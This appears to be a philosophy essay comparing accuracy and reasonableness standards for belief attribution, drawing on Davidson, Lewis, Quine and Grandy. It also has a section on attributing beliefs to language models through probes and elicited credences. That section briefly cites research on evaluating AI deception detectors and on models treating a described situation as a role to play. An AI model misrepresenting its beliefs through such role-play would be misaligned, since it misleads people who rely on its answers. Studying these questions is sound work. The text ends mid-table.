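# Accuracy or reasonableness: which standard to use when attributing beliefs

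## What it means to credit someone with a belief

To attribute a belief to someone is to say how she takes the world to be. Philosophers disagree about what makes one attribution better than another when several fit everything she does. Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar town has read a printed timetable, which is her only information about the trains. It lists the last train home at 21:40, but this is a misprint, and the train leaves at 21:10. It is now mid-afternoon, and she has neither mentioned the train to anyone nor done anything about catching it. What time does she believe the train leaves?

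Nothing the traveller has done so far rules out either departure time. An interpreter who follows the accuracy standard prefers the attribution on which her beliefs are true, at least on suitable topics, and so credits her with believing that the train leaves at 21:10. An interpreter who follows the reasonableness standard prefers the attribution on which she believes what her evidence and training would reasonably lead her to believe, errors included, and so credits her with believing that it leaves at 21:40. Most people will find 21:40 the obvious answer, but a defender of accuracy can reply that a departure time learned from a single sheet of paper is not a suitable topic, or that the standard applies to a person's beliefs taken together and allows for a few false ones. A third standard, the knowledge standard, favours the attribution on which the subject knows as much as possible. Its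 verdict here is less clear, since the traveller is in no position to know that the train leaves at 21:10, and nobody can know that it leaves at 21:40.

The case depends on the traveller not having acted yet. Once she strolls to the station at 21:30, it is hard, though not impossible, to maintain that she believes the train leaves at 21:10. What a person does depends on what she wants as well as what she believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often allows one to predict the third. So an interpreter could still credit the traveller with the 21:10 belief by supposing that she wants to miss her train. The choice of standard matters most when behaviour leaves a person's beliefs unclear, and hardly matters when an interpreter sees her run for the 21:10.

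The traveller is the subject, the person or system whose beliefs are in question, and whoever says what she believes is the interpreter. A belief is an attitude of holding something true, and what she holds true is a proposition, for instance that the last train leaves at 21:40. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes standing beliefs from judgments that are active at the moment. For example, he believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep. The traveller's belief about the train is a standing belief while she looks round the cathedral. If she believes it leaves at 21:40, she has made an explicable error, a false belief that her evidence or training makes understandable.

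Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and a careful traveller might have credence 0.9 that the train leaves at 21:40 and keep the remaining 0.1 for misprints and changes of schedule. One way to get at such numbers is to pay people for forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe payment by the Brier score: someone who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If her real credence is p, she expects to receive

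1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

which is greatest when x = p. With a credence of 0.9, the traveller expects 91 cents if she announces 0.9, 90 cents if she announces certainty and 75 cents if she announces 0.5. She does best to report what she really thinks, provided that she cares about the money and about nothing else that the report might affect.

An interpreter usually knows what the subject's words mean and roughly what people want. David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines having to interpret a man, Karl, without this help. We know every physical fact about Karl, including his physical history and how his parts would behave in other circumstances, but nothing about his particular mind and language. The problem of radical interpretation is to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson, to whom Lewis was replying, had allowed the interpreter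 less evidence. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) asks for a theory that someone could check without understanding the language or having detailed information about the speaker's beliefs, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together.

One might think that with as much information as Lewis allows, nothing would remain for a standard to decide. The traveller, after all, would answer "21:40" if someone asked her, and would finish her coffee at 21:05 without hurrying. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, stresses that dispositions like these matter on Lewis's considered view even if nothing ever triggers them: a man can fear clowns though the circus never comes to town. This does favour 21:40, and anyone who uses the timetable against the accuracy standard should admit that some of the case's force comes from here. But Lewis held that even a perfect fit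 with the causal roles of a subject's states leaves the content of her beliefs badly underdetermined, and that an interpreter needs further constraints to break the ties. Elliott compares the measurement of temperature. The relations of hotter and colder leave open which number to give to freezing water, and a scale needs fixed points from somewhere else. For beliefs, the fixed points come from a view about what it makes sense for the subject to believe and want, which is where accuracy and reasonableness compete. (The comparison limps a little. Celsius and Fahrenheit can both be right about a kettle, whereas 21:10 and 21:40 can hardly both be right about the traveller.)

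### Correct beliefs and correct attributions

One tempting argument for the accuracy standard appeals to the nature of belief. On the usual view, a belief is correct if and only if it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* notes that there is nothing defective in imagining that snow is black, but there is something wrong with believing it. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) build this standard into the concept of belief, so that classifying an attitude as a belief, rather than an assumption or a fantasy, already involves applying the standard to it. On this argument, an interpreter trying to work out what someone believes should look for true beliefs.

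This does not follow, because the truth norm concerns what makes a belief correct, whereas accuracy and reasonableness are rival views about what makes an attribution of belief correct. An attribution is correct if the subject has the belief, even if the belief is false, just as a chess score sheet can be a good record of a bad move. Nor does the norm imply that people mostly comply with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this confusion, explaining that it is essential to belief that the norm applies, but that many beliefs violate it. If the traveller believes that the train leaves at 21:40, her belief is incorrect, but she must have the belief for it to be incorrect.

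The truth norm leads to the accuracy standard only with a further premise, roughly that an interpreter should present the subject as believing what she ought to believe. This is one form of the principle of charity, the rule that a correct interpretation must present the subject favourably. Even with this premise, it matters which "ought" is meant. Steglich-Petersen (2014) observes that we assess beliefs as correct or incorrect by their truth, and as justified or unjustified by the strength of the evidence for them. The belief that the train leaves at 21:40 is incorrect but justified, while the belief that it leaves at 21:10 would be correct but, in someone with only this timetable, unjustified. An interpreter can be charitable to the traveller by presenting her as correct or as justified, and the truth norm alone gives no reason to prefer either.

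Shah and Velleman's account of how beliefs form favors reasonableness, if anything. They hold that belief is regulated for truth, which means in part that beliefs tend to form in response to evidence, grow stronger with more of it, and disappear when the evidence goes against them. Because this regulation relies on evidence, it can work properly and still produce a false belief, as when someone reads a misprint. Shah and Velleman also allow that wishful thinking sometimes influences belief, so a person may well believe things that are neither true nor reasonable. Either standard therefore seems to be at most a presumption.

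### What settles the facts, and how one finds them out

Lewis asks how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another, and he uses an all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise that problem. He says explicitly that he is not asking how anyone could discover what Karl believes. Someone who recommends a standard may therefore be offering either an account of what it is to have a belief or a method for working out which beliefs somebody has, and an argument for the method need not support the account.

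Suppose a friend hears that the traveller has looked up the last train. The friend knows that the real time is 21:10 but doesn't know about the misprint. The friend has good reason to guess that she believes 21:10, because most timetables are right and most people can read them. Presuming that a person's beliefs are true is therefore a useful method for an interpreter who has not seen that person's evidence. But this does not show that the truth about the train helps determine what she believes, and once the friend sees the page, that reason for the guess is gone.

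A standard for attributing beliefs has stronger consequences if it is taken as an account of what belief is. On Elliott's reading, Davidson thought that having a belief just is being someone to whom the principles of interpretation assign that belief, while Lewis thought that beliefs are inner states, which we identify by the causal role they typically play in creatures of the subject's kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, illustrates the idea with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. A defective 58C in the same state also has that number in register 17, even though the state does not play its normal role there.

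Lewis says the same of people. Whichever scheme of interpretation does best overall for the subject's kind is correct because it does best, and no further fact could make it wrong. Where several schemes tie for best and disagree, what the subject believes is to that extent indeterminate. Both sides can use this view. One false belief about a train does not refute a scheme that finds people mostly right. But an interpreter who assigns 21:10 to the traveller must do the same for everyone who reads a misprint, and that scheme will do badly as soon as some of them set out for the station.

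### Language models as subjects

Anyone who attributes beliefs to a language model faces the same choice. A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. Given "New Orleans is in", Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of computations, called layers, then modifies each list using information from earlier tokens. These lists are the model's activations. They change with the text, while the weights, the numbers that govern the computations, stay fixed after training. Chalmers locates standing attitudes in the weights and active judgments in the activations.

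Developers train these models in two phases. In pretraining, they give the model the beginning of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over a very large body of text. The text stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and a model without newer information may be wrong about things that have changed since then. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further to adjust its behaviour or knowledge, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Researchers can also train or prompt a model to accept a chosen claim, usually a false one, called an implanted fact.

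Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that the usual ways of eliciting beliefs would work on a language model. One such method is to pay the subject according to the Brier score, but a model cannot receive money, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. Researchers can, however, read every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person. A probe uses this access. It is a small separate model that takes some of the language model's activations as input, without seeing the text, and estimates whether the language model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein liken this to telling from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim she is thinking about.

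In a simple probe, a researcher runs many true and false sentences through a language model and records the activations h for each. The researcher then searches for a list of numbers w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. If the same w and b also sort sentences held back from the search, the activations carry some information that correlates with truth. But this may be because the true sentences share some other property. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding when a representation should count as belief-like.

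Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that the models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald) describes the view that a model passes on what people have written and believes none of it, then raises a difficulty for that view. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard for a purely pretrained model's internal states is fit with the training text rather than truth, so these states may not be beliefs even if they represent the world, though fine-tuning for truthfulness could change this.

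The choice of standard arises however that debate is settled. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts a deliberately modest definition, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief yields good predictions of its behavior. Someone who speaks of a model's beliefs only as a useful description in this sense still has to say which beliefs it has, and may have to choose between a true one and one that the model's training would explain.

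There is now good evidence that the description is useful. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked how probable something was. Others asked for a decision and framed the same choice in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeds 20%, or that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that it may take a bet that wins four points or loses one. Smolin and Wilder then used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, in effect a credence, and used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly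 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simply asking the best models for a probability provided over 90% of this predictive power, which suggests that Herrmann and Levinstein were too pessimistic about asking, at least for these models. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was framed as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder infer the model's credence from its answers, without checking whether the patient has the disease or the player is the werewolf. When the answers are this consistent, an interpreter can infer much of what the model believes before considering accuracy or reasonableness. But each test asked for a single decision about a clearly stated case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat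 the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A false answer may then express a belief or be part of the role, and an interpreter often can't tell which from the answer alone.

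## The case for accuracy

Neil Wilson gave the accuracy standard its simplest form in *Substances without Substrata* (1959), in a rule about how names refer that he called the principle of charity. In his example, which Siantonas (2023) retells, Charles uses the name "Caesar" in five sentences. We understand all his other words but know no Roman history, so we have to examine every individual in the universe to find out whom he means. One man fits the sentence that says Caesar was married to Boudica, the British queen who rebelled against Rome. Another man fits the other four sentences.

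| What Charles says | If he means Julius Caesar | If he means Boudica's husband |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar conquered Gaul | true | false |
| Caesar crossed the Rubicon | true | false |
| Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March | true | false |
| Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) | true | false |
| Caesar was married to Boudica | false | true |
| Number true | 4 | 1 |

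Wilson's rule is to choose whoever makes "the largest possible number of Charles' statements true". Charles is therefore talking about Julius Caesar and has one false belief about him.

This is surely the right answer, and Wilson meant the rule to explain why it is right, not just how we might guess it. He gave no direct argument for the rule. Siantonas suggests one on his behalf, treating Charles's sentences as if they introduced the name. "Caesar" then refers to whoever conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, and so on, or to whoever meets most of these conditions if nobody meets them all. But this works only if "conquered Gaul" already has a meaning, so it cannot fully explain how to interpret an unknown language.

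The rule also takes no account of how Charles came by his beliefs. Siantonas imagines that Charles memorised eight sentences about Caesar in his youth, four true and four false, and has since happened to forget three of the false ones. This history might matter to a philosopher who uses knowledge rather than truth as the standard, but it makes no difference to Wilson's count. One can extend the case by supposing that all four falsehoods were true of Boudica's husband. The rule then implies that "Caesar", as the young Charles used it, was tied between two men, and that he came to mean Julius Caesar by forgetting things, which is hard to believe.

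### Quine on bad translations

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine applied Wilson's principle to a harder problem, in which a linguist has to translate the language of a remote people without a dictionary or interpreter. She can observe which sentences the speakers accept or reject, and in what circumstances. Quine says she should translate a word as "not" if adding it to a sentence reliably turns acceptance into rejection, and as "and" if the speakers accept a compound sentence formed with it only when they accept both parts. He advises against translations that have the speakers accepting contradictions, because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation".

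Siantonas compares this to Hume's argument that a false report is always more likely than a miracle. Suppose the linguist's draft translation has people denying, in a downpour, that it is raining. If she puts the chance that they would make such a mistake at 1 in 10,000 and the chance that her draft is wrong here at 1 in 20, then a bad translation is 500 times as likely. Ten years later Quine summed up his advice as "Save the obvious". Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, explains that by "obvious" Quine meant whatever nearly everyone will accept without hesitation. The linguist should translate such sentences into English sentences that are true and, preferably, obvious too.

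Quine's advice is much weaker than Wilson's rule. It tells the linguist to avoid attributing gross errors, but doesn't require her to make as many beliefs true as she can, and, as Jackman notes, it has little bearing on beliefs that are not obvious. How likely people are to be wrong also depends on the topic. A whole people is unlikely to miss a downpour but could easily have a false theory of what the sky is made of. So Quine's reasoning supports attributing true beliefs where people are well placed to form them, and in those cases an interpreter who follows the reasonableness standard will attribute the same beliefs.

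It is also unclear how much Quine wanted to claim. Jackman thinks *Word and Object* offers translators only common-sense advice, but Gibson (2010) argues in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* that Quine took charity to be part of what makes an attribution correct.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson held that charity is a condition of understanding anyone at all. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, describes a person's acceptance of a sentence as "the vector of two forces", what he means by it and what he believes. Davidson's German speaker Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining and not otherwise. The sentence might mean that it is raining, in which case Kurt is right about the weather, or it might mean that the weather is dry, in which case he is always wrong about it. Both hypotheses fit what he accepts. Davidson argues from this that most beliefs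 are true.

1. An interpreter who starts from scratch can find out which sentences a speaker accepts, and when, before knowing what they mean or what the speaker believes.
2. Which sentences he accepts depends both on what they mean and on what he believes.
3. So the interpreter can work out the meanings only by assuming something about the beliefs.
4. The only assumption available at the start is that the speaker generally agrees with the interpreter.
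5. So anyone we can interpret agrees with us on most matters.
6. An interpreter who knew everything would also find that the speaker agreed with him on most matters.
7. So anyone whom it is possible to interpret has mostly true beliefs.

Davidson sums up the position in the words "Charity is forced on us".

An interpreter may not be able to get even the initial evidence. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson’s Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, sees no reason to think that we could tell, before understanding a word of the language, whether a speaker takes a sentence to be true or merely probable or desirable. Davidson relied on the fact that accepting a sentence is a single attitude, which an interpreter can look for without drawing fine distinctions among beliefs. He later added that the interpreter must also work out the speaker's desires from the start, which complicates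 the method but leaves the argument much the same.

It is hard to deny that acceptance depends on both meaning and belief. In Davidson's example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each. The friend may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for what we call a ketch. Davidson thinks the second is more plausible if the friend has good eyesight and had a clear view. This seems right, because we credit the friend with a true belief about the mast when he was in a position to see it. In fog, we would be more inclined to say that he had made a mistake.

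The example therefore casts doubt on the claim that an interpreter can begin only by assuming general agreement. Bennett calls ignoring error merely the simplest of many ways to start a theory. An interpreter could instead assume that Kurt believes what anyone with normal senses would believe in his place. On a wet day this gives the same translation of "Es regnet". It does better in a case Jackman discusses, in which a man walking down a street takes water dripping from air conditioners for rain. If an interpreter makes all his statements true, "It is raining" will have to be true of dripping air conditioners as well. It is more natural to say that he is mistaken, since the drips feel like rain from where he is standing. Davidson could agree, because he lets the interpreter allow for explicable error. But an interpreter who makes that allowance is already assuming something about what the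 man could tell from the street.

Having to begin by assuming agreement does not mean that we must end up finding it. One can start a crossword by pencilling in guesses and later rub most of them out. Davidson argues that an interpreter could not do the same, because a belief is about something only through its connections with other beliefs. Siantonas gives the example of someone who says that there is milk in the fridge. If we cannot suppose that she believes there is a fridge in the house, or that fridges are cold, we have little reason to think she is talking about milk and a fridge. In *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism*, Båve quotes Davidson's example of a man who says that there is a hippopotamus in his refrigerator. The man adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, that it cost a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. It soon becomes clear that by "hippopotamus"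 he means an orange.

This is the best part of Davidson's case, because we plainly do give up the obvious translation of a word when it would leave the speaker talking nonsense. As Båve observes, the example supports a comparative rule that we should not attribute wild errors when a better interpretation is available. In this example there is a better one, since interpreting the word as "orange" makes everything the man says sensible. It does not follow that a speaker must be mostly right when every available interpretation makes him mostly wrong.

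In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson entertained the suggestion that the ancients did not really believe that the earth was flat, because people so wrong about the earth may not have been thinking about it. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against the flat-earth view and named Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus among those who held it. If the suggestion were right, Aristotle would have been arguing against a view that nobody held. The belief was also sensible until there was compelling evidence against it, such as the different stars that travellers see from distant places. And the ancients lived on the earth and dug in it, which seems enough to make their false beliefs beliefs about the earth. Bennett, in a related objection, suspects that Davidson is assuming that we can think of a particular thing only as whatever fits a long list of our beliefs, and he rejects that assumption.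 He allows that too much *unreason* might prevent us from understanding someone, but sees no argument that too much falsehood would.

### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson argues that nobody could be mostly wrong about how things are. This is his best-known answer to the objection that, even if we can interpret only those who agree with us, we and they might all be wrong. He gives it in his 1983 essay *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001). He imagines an interpreter who knows everything about the world, and also knows what would cause a given speaker to accept any sentence. This interpreter uses the same method as the rest of us, so he finds the speaker largely right by the interpreter's own standards. Because those standards are correct, the speaker is largely right.

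Bennett accepts that the inference is valid but rejects its conclusion, and therefore its premise. It seems perfectly possible for someone who knew everything to understand a person who was mostly mistaken. If so, Davidson's premise that an interpreter must share most of a speaker's beliefs is false. Bennett finds nothing unintelligible in a creature whose bad luck and poor intellect make most of its beliefs false, even on simple matters.

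Critics also commonly object that no omniscient interpreter exists, and that we can learn nothing about people as they are from what he would find if he did. This objection seems less serious, because Davidson can stipulate that the interpreter only watches, so that his presence would not change what anyone believes.

The argument then depends on whether the interpreter has to use Davidson's method. In the 1983 essay, Davidson defends the method by arguing that in the plainest cases we must "take the objects of a belief to be the causes of that belief". Rain regularly causes Kurt to accept "Es regnet", so the sentence is about rain. Now suppose a brain has spent its whole life in a vat, where a computer gives it the experiences of an ordinary human life. An omniscient interpreter who follows the method will find that some state of the computer regularly causes the brain to accept "It is raining".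 He will take the sentence to be about that state and conclude that the brain is usually right. Siantonas thinks it far more natural to say that the brain has many false beliefs about an external world. An interpreter who follows the reasonableness standard can say so, because the brain has had the same experiences that lead the rest of us to believe in rain.

Colin McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, turns the same worry into a reductio. He argues that if interpretation were inherently charitable, sceptical doubts about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which is absurd. This probably would not have troubled Davidson much, since he set out to show that the sceptic is wrong, and a doubt can arise even if it has an answer. But many people will feel more certain that the brain in the vat is mistaken than they are of any premise about how interpretation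 must work.

Even if the omniscient interpreter argument succeeds, it doesn't show that any particular belief is true. Davidson insists that any one of our beliefs may be false, and denies only that all of them could be. If somebody put the traveller's brain in a vat tonight, her word "rain" would still get its meaning from a lifetime of actual rain, and Davidson could agree that from then on she would often be wrong about the weather. A guarantee that she is right about most things also doesn't help an interpreter decide whether she believes that her train leaves at 21:10 or at 21:40.

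### Counting beliefs

It is hard to count a person's beliefs, so it is unclear what it means to say that most of them are true. Wilson's rule looks precise because Charles produces exactly five sentences. But if Charles knows who Boudica was, he presumably also believes that Caesar was married to a queen, to a Briton, to a leader of the Iceni and to a rebel against Rome. With these four added to the table, five beliefs are true of Boudica's husband and four of Caesar. The belief that Caesar conquered Gaul has many consequences too, and either column can be extended for ever. Jackman points out that someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, and so on without end.

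Davidson conceded in the 1983 essay that there is no useful way to count beliefs, and so no clear meaning to the idea that most of them are true. He thought it somewhat better to say there is a presumption in favour of any belief that coheres with a significant mass of a person's other beliefs. That wording avoids giving a number, though "a significant mass" still sounds like a quantity.

Jackman's more developed reply is to weigh beliefs instead of counting them. One belief outweighs another if the subject would keep the first and give up the second on learning that at least one of them was false. The same test applies to sets of beliefs, so the endless consequences of a belief about John's dogs add nothing to its weight. To interpret Charles, we tell him that the man who conquered Gaul was not the man who married Boudica, and see which claim he withdraws. Most likely he withdraws the claim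 about the marriage, so the name refers to Julius Caesar however many consequences that claim has. If a person would keep A over B, B over C and C over A, Jackman accepts that what she means may be somewhat indeterminate.

The reply works for Wilson's rule, which only requires comparing candidates. It does less to support the conclusion that most of anyone's beliefs are true, which requires something like a proportion. Gibson finds both ideas in Davidson's early papers, as a principle of making beliefs as true as possible and a principle that they must reach some threshold of truth. Against the first principle, Båve points out that if truth were all that mattered, we could take every sentence a person accepts to mean that 1 = 1. Kurt stops accepting "Es regnet" when the rain stops, which rules out that reading of the sentence, but we need some further constraint for sentences he accepts whatever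 the weather. The second principle sets a threshold that is either too easy or too hard to meet. If it applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, many true beliefs about weather and boats can make up for any amount of error about the gods. If it applies to each word separately, the Vikings could not have had all those false beliefs about Odin.

### Being wrong about the stars

The Vikings' beliefs about Odin were false because Odin did not exist. McGinn argued in 1977 that people can also be massively wrong about something that does exist. In the example Båve reports, ancient people believe that the stars are holes in the dome of the sky that let through light from outside. They are wrong about what stars are, how far away they are and why they shine. Yet their false beliefs plainly seem to be about the stars, which they can see and point to.

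The accuracy standard has a reasonable defence against McGinn's example. The same people know that the stars come out at night, are higher than the trees, and keep their places relative to one another as they cross the sky. Anyone who says they are wrong about *most* things to do with stars is counting beliefs, which neither side is entitled to do. No other interpretation makes them more accurate, since there are no holes in the sky for their word to refer to, so an interpreter who wants them to be as right as possible will still take them to be talking about stars. The example does count against the stronger doctrine that one must be largely right about what sort of thing something is to think about it, which is the doctrine that caused the problem with the flat earth.

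Saul Kripke's example of the logician Kurt Gödel is harder to answer. Suppose that everything a speaker believes about Gödel is false of him and true of some other man. The speaker still seems to be talking about Gödel, although Wilson's count favours the other man by a wide margin. Jackman answers such cases partly by insisting that the rule is not strictly numerical and applies to a speaker's whole language at once. For example, the speaker may assume that he is using the name for the man other people call Gödel, and he might give up all his other beliefs about Gödel before that one. If this assumption has enough weight, the rule gives the right answer. But it then picks out Gödel almost entirely because of the speaker's link to other people who use the name, rather than because the speaker is right about Gödel.

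McGinn's alternative is for an interpreter to work out what perceptual experiences the subject is having before attributing beliefs and meanings. An interpreter of the ancient stargazers would begin with their experience of points of light against a dark background, and could easily understand how someone might take the points for holes.

### From maximising agreement to excusing error

Davidson never held that an interpreter must always avoid attributing error. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) he first asks for a theory that will "maximize agreement" by making speakers right as often as possible. But within about a page he allows for intelligible error and for some mistakes being likelier than others, and he speaks of optimising agreement instead of maximising it. In his address of December 1973, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he also uses "optimizes" and explains that this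 leaves room for explicable error. In the 1983 essay he still favours interpretations that preserve truth as far as possible, so the change in wording was not the start of a steady retreat from truth.

Båve describes Davidson's amended principle of charity as a matter of minimising *inexplicable* error. Suppose an interpreter applies it to the traveller with the misprinted timetable. If she believes that the train leaves at 21:40, she is wrong, but the misprint explains her error. If she believes that it leaves at 21:10, she is right. Neither belief is an inexplicable error, so the principle gives the interpreter no reason to attribute one rather than the other. The reasonableness standard does give a reason to choose 21:40, because on that standard a true belief that comes from nowhere needs explaining as much as a false one. Davidson's amendment excuses some false beliefs but doesn't count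 against lucky true ones, and to that extent it remains a mild version of the accuracy standard.

Davidson could break the tie, but only by appealing to rationality rather than truth. He also required an interpreter to find people largely rational, though Jackman complains that Davidson failed to distinguish this requirement from charity. It would be irrational for the traveller to believe 21:10 after reading that timetable, so the requirement favours 21:40.

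The same distinction helps in assessing Richard Grandy's 1973 objection that charity can lead an interpreter to credit someone with a true belief that the person had no means of forming. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, on which the beliefs we attribute should be related to one another and to the world much as our own are. Some of Davidson's defenders say that the objection is sound against Quine's principle but fails against Davidson's more refined one. Their claim about Quine is doubtful, because translators can follow his warning against attributing silly errors without attributing true beliefs that nobody could have acquired. The objection applies much better to Wilson's rule.

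The half about Davidson is correct only because of a requirement he added later. He held that, in the plainest cases, a belief is about whatever causes it, so a person cannot have such a belief about something that has never affected him. This answers Grandy's objection to attributing true beliefs that we cannot explain the person having. Davidson's allowance for explicable error does not answer it, because it covers only false beliefs.

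## The case for reasonableness

Grandy supported his objection with an example in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He is looking at a man who is holding a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who tries to make Paul's statement true will take him to be talking about the man in the garden. But Paul doesn't know this man exists, so he is surely talking about the man in front of him, and he is mistaken.

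Gibson quotes Grandy's remark that it is better to credit Paul with "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth". The falsehood is easy to explain, because a martini glass usually has a martini in it and Paul may have misheard something. In Gibson's version of the story, the man nearby is a philatelist. Nothing that Paul has seen or heard would lead him to a belief about the man in the garden. Crediting him with the falsehood also helps to predict what he will do. If he wants to discuss Kant, he will talk to the man holding the glass of water and be surprised to hear about stamps. An interpreter who credited him with the truth would expect him to look for the garden door.

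A defender of accuracy could object that the example confuses Paul's words with his belief. "The man with a martini" literally fits only the man in the garden, so perhaps Paul said something true while believing something false. But the example does not depend on the description fitting only one man. In the version in *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas 2023), both men are holding martinis, and Paul still seems to be talking about the one he can see.

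A more serious objection is that the example shows that causes matter, not that reasonableness does. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, discusses a similar case, in which a man misjudges the character of a stranger he is looking at. McGlynn draws the immediate lesson that interpreters must respect the causal connections between speakers and the things they speak about. On this view, one could keep the accuracy standard, add Davidson's requirement that beliefs be about their causes, and attribute the right beliefs to Paul.

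But this addition doesn't help with the traveller and her misprinted timetable. Her belief is about the same train, and she has the same causal connection to it, whether she believes it leaves at 21:10 or 21:40. To prefer 21:40, an interpreter has to consider what the timetable gave her reason to think. A defender of accuracy also can't dismiss such cases as isolated exceptions among a person's beliefs, because we can construct one for anyone whose evidence is misleading, by adding a truth that she had no way of learning.

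Grandy's principle of humanity comes from the view that we translate people's words and attribute beliefs to them largely to predict what they will do, and that we make these predictions by asking what we would do in their position. Siantonas illustrates how a translation can make this impossible. On one translation, a bridegroom wants to dance with his bride but expects to look clumsy, and we can guess that he will dance anyway. On another, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal, and we have no idea what he will do next.

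The principle also improves on Quine's advice to save the obvious. As Gibson explains, Grandy pointed out that what is obvious to a person depends on her attention, her expectations and her past. The person who filled the glass finds it obvious that it contains water, but Paul does not.

### Lewis's improved charity

Lewis developed the same idea in more detail a year later. His principle of charity requires us to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. On a crude version, Karl ought to believe what we believe, so we credit him with our own beliefs as far as the other constraints on interpretation allow. Lewis thinks it would be more charitable to allow that Karl's life may have led him understandably into error, so he makes two changes to the crude version.

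One change is to stop crediting Karl with beliefs of ours that his life has given him no reason to share. This removes some attributions without replacing them. If Karl were the traveller, we would no longer say he believes the train leaves at 21:10, but we would not yet say what he does believe. The other change is to credit him with the errors that we "would have made, or should have made" with his evidence and training. We would then say he believes the train leaves at 21:40. Davidson's allowance for explicable error permits this attribution, whereas Lewis's principle requires it. According to Gibson, Davidson later agreed with Lewis that charity should make a speaker intelligible rather than make his beliefs the same as ours.

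Lewis then suggests a more exact principle. An inductive method is a rule that takes a body of evidence and returns a set of beliefs or degrees of belief. An interpretation of Karl is acceptable only if there is some inductive method M such that

M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

where "evidence" means a whole life history of it. There must also be a common system of basic values V that leads from beliefs to desires:

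V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires

V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

Karl can therefore want strange things without having strange values. If he has read that the tap water is poisonous, he will want to wash in bottled water, as we would in his place.

Lewis says the word "approximately" is important here. Karl's upbringing gives him evidence, but it may also change how he responds to evidence and what he cares about. For example, it may have taught him to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel. If common sense told us exactly how training changes people, we could build this into the principle. Since it does not, Lewis says we must pretend that everyone has the same method and values, and not apply the principle too strictly.

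### Ninety white swans

Suppose that we have seen 100 swans, 90 of them white, and that Karl has seen 20, all of them white. How confident is he that the next swan will be white? We need an inductive method, and a simple one is the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Someone who has seen n swans, s of them white, should have credence

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

that the next one will be white. This is the right answer for someone who started out thinking every possible proportion of white swans equally likely, and who treats the swans she sees as a random sample. It amounts to pretending that one has already seen two extra swans, one white and one not.

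By this rule our credence is 91/102, or about 0.89. On the crude version of charity, we say that Karl's credence is also 0.89. On the improved version, we say that it is 21/22, or about 0.95, because that is the credence our method gives when applied to his evidence. If 90% of swans are white, Karl is further from the truth than we are, but he is not being unreasonable, since he has never come across a swan of another colour.

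The example also shows how much depends on "approximately". Someone who has learned to beware of hasty generalisation might pretend to have seen ten extra swans, five of them white, instead of two. Her credence would be (s + 5)/(n + 10).

| | White swans seen | Rule of succession | More cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
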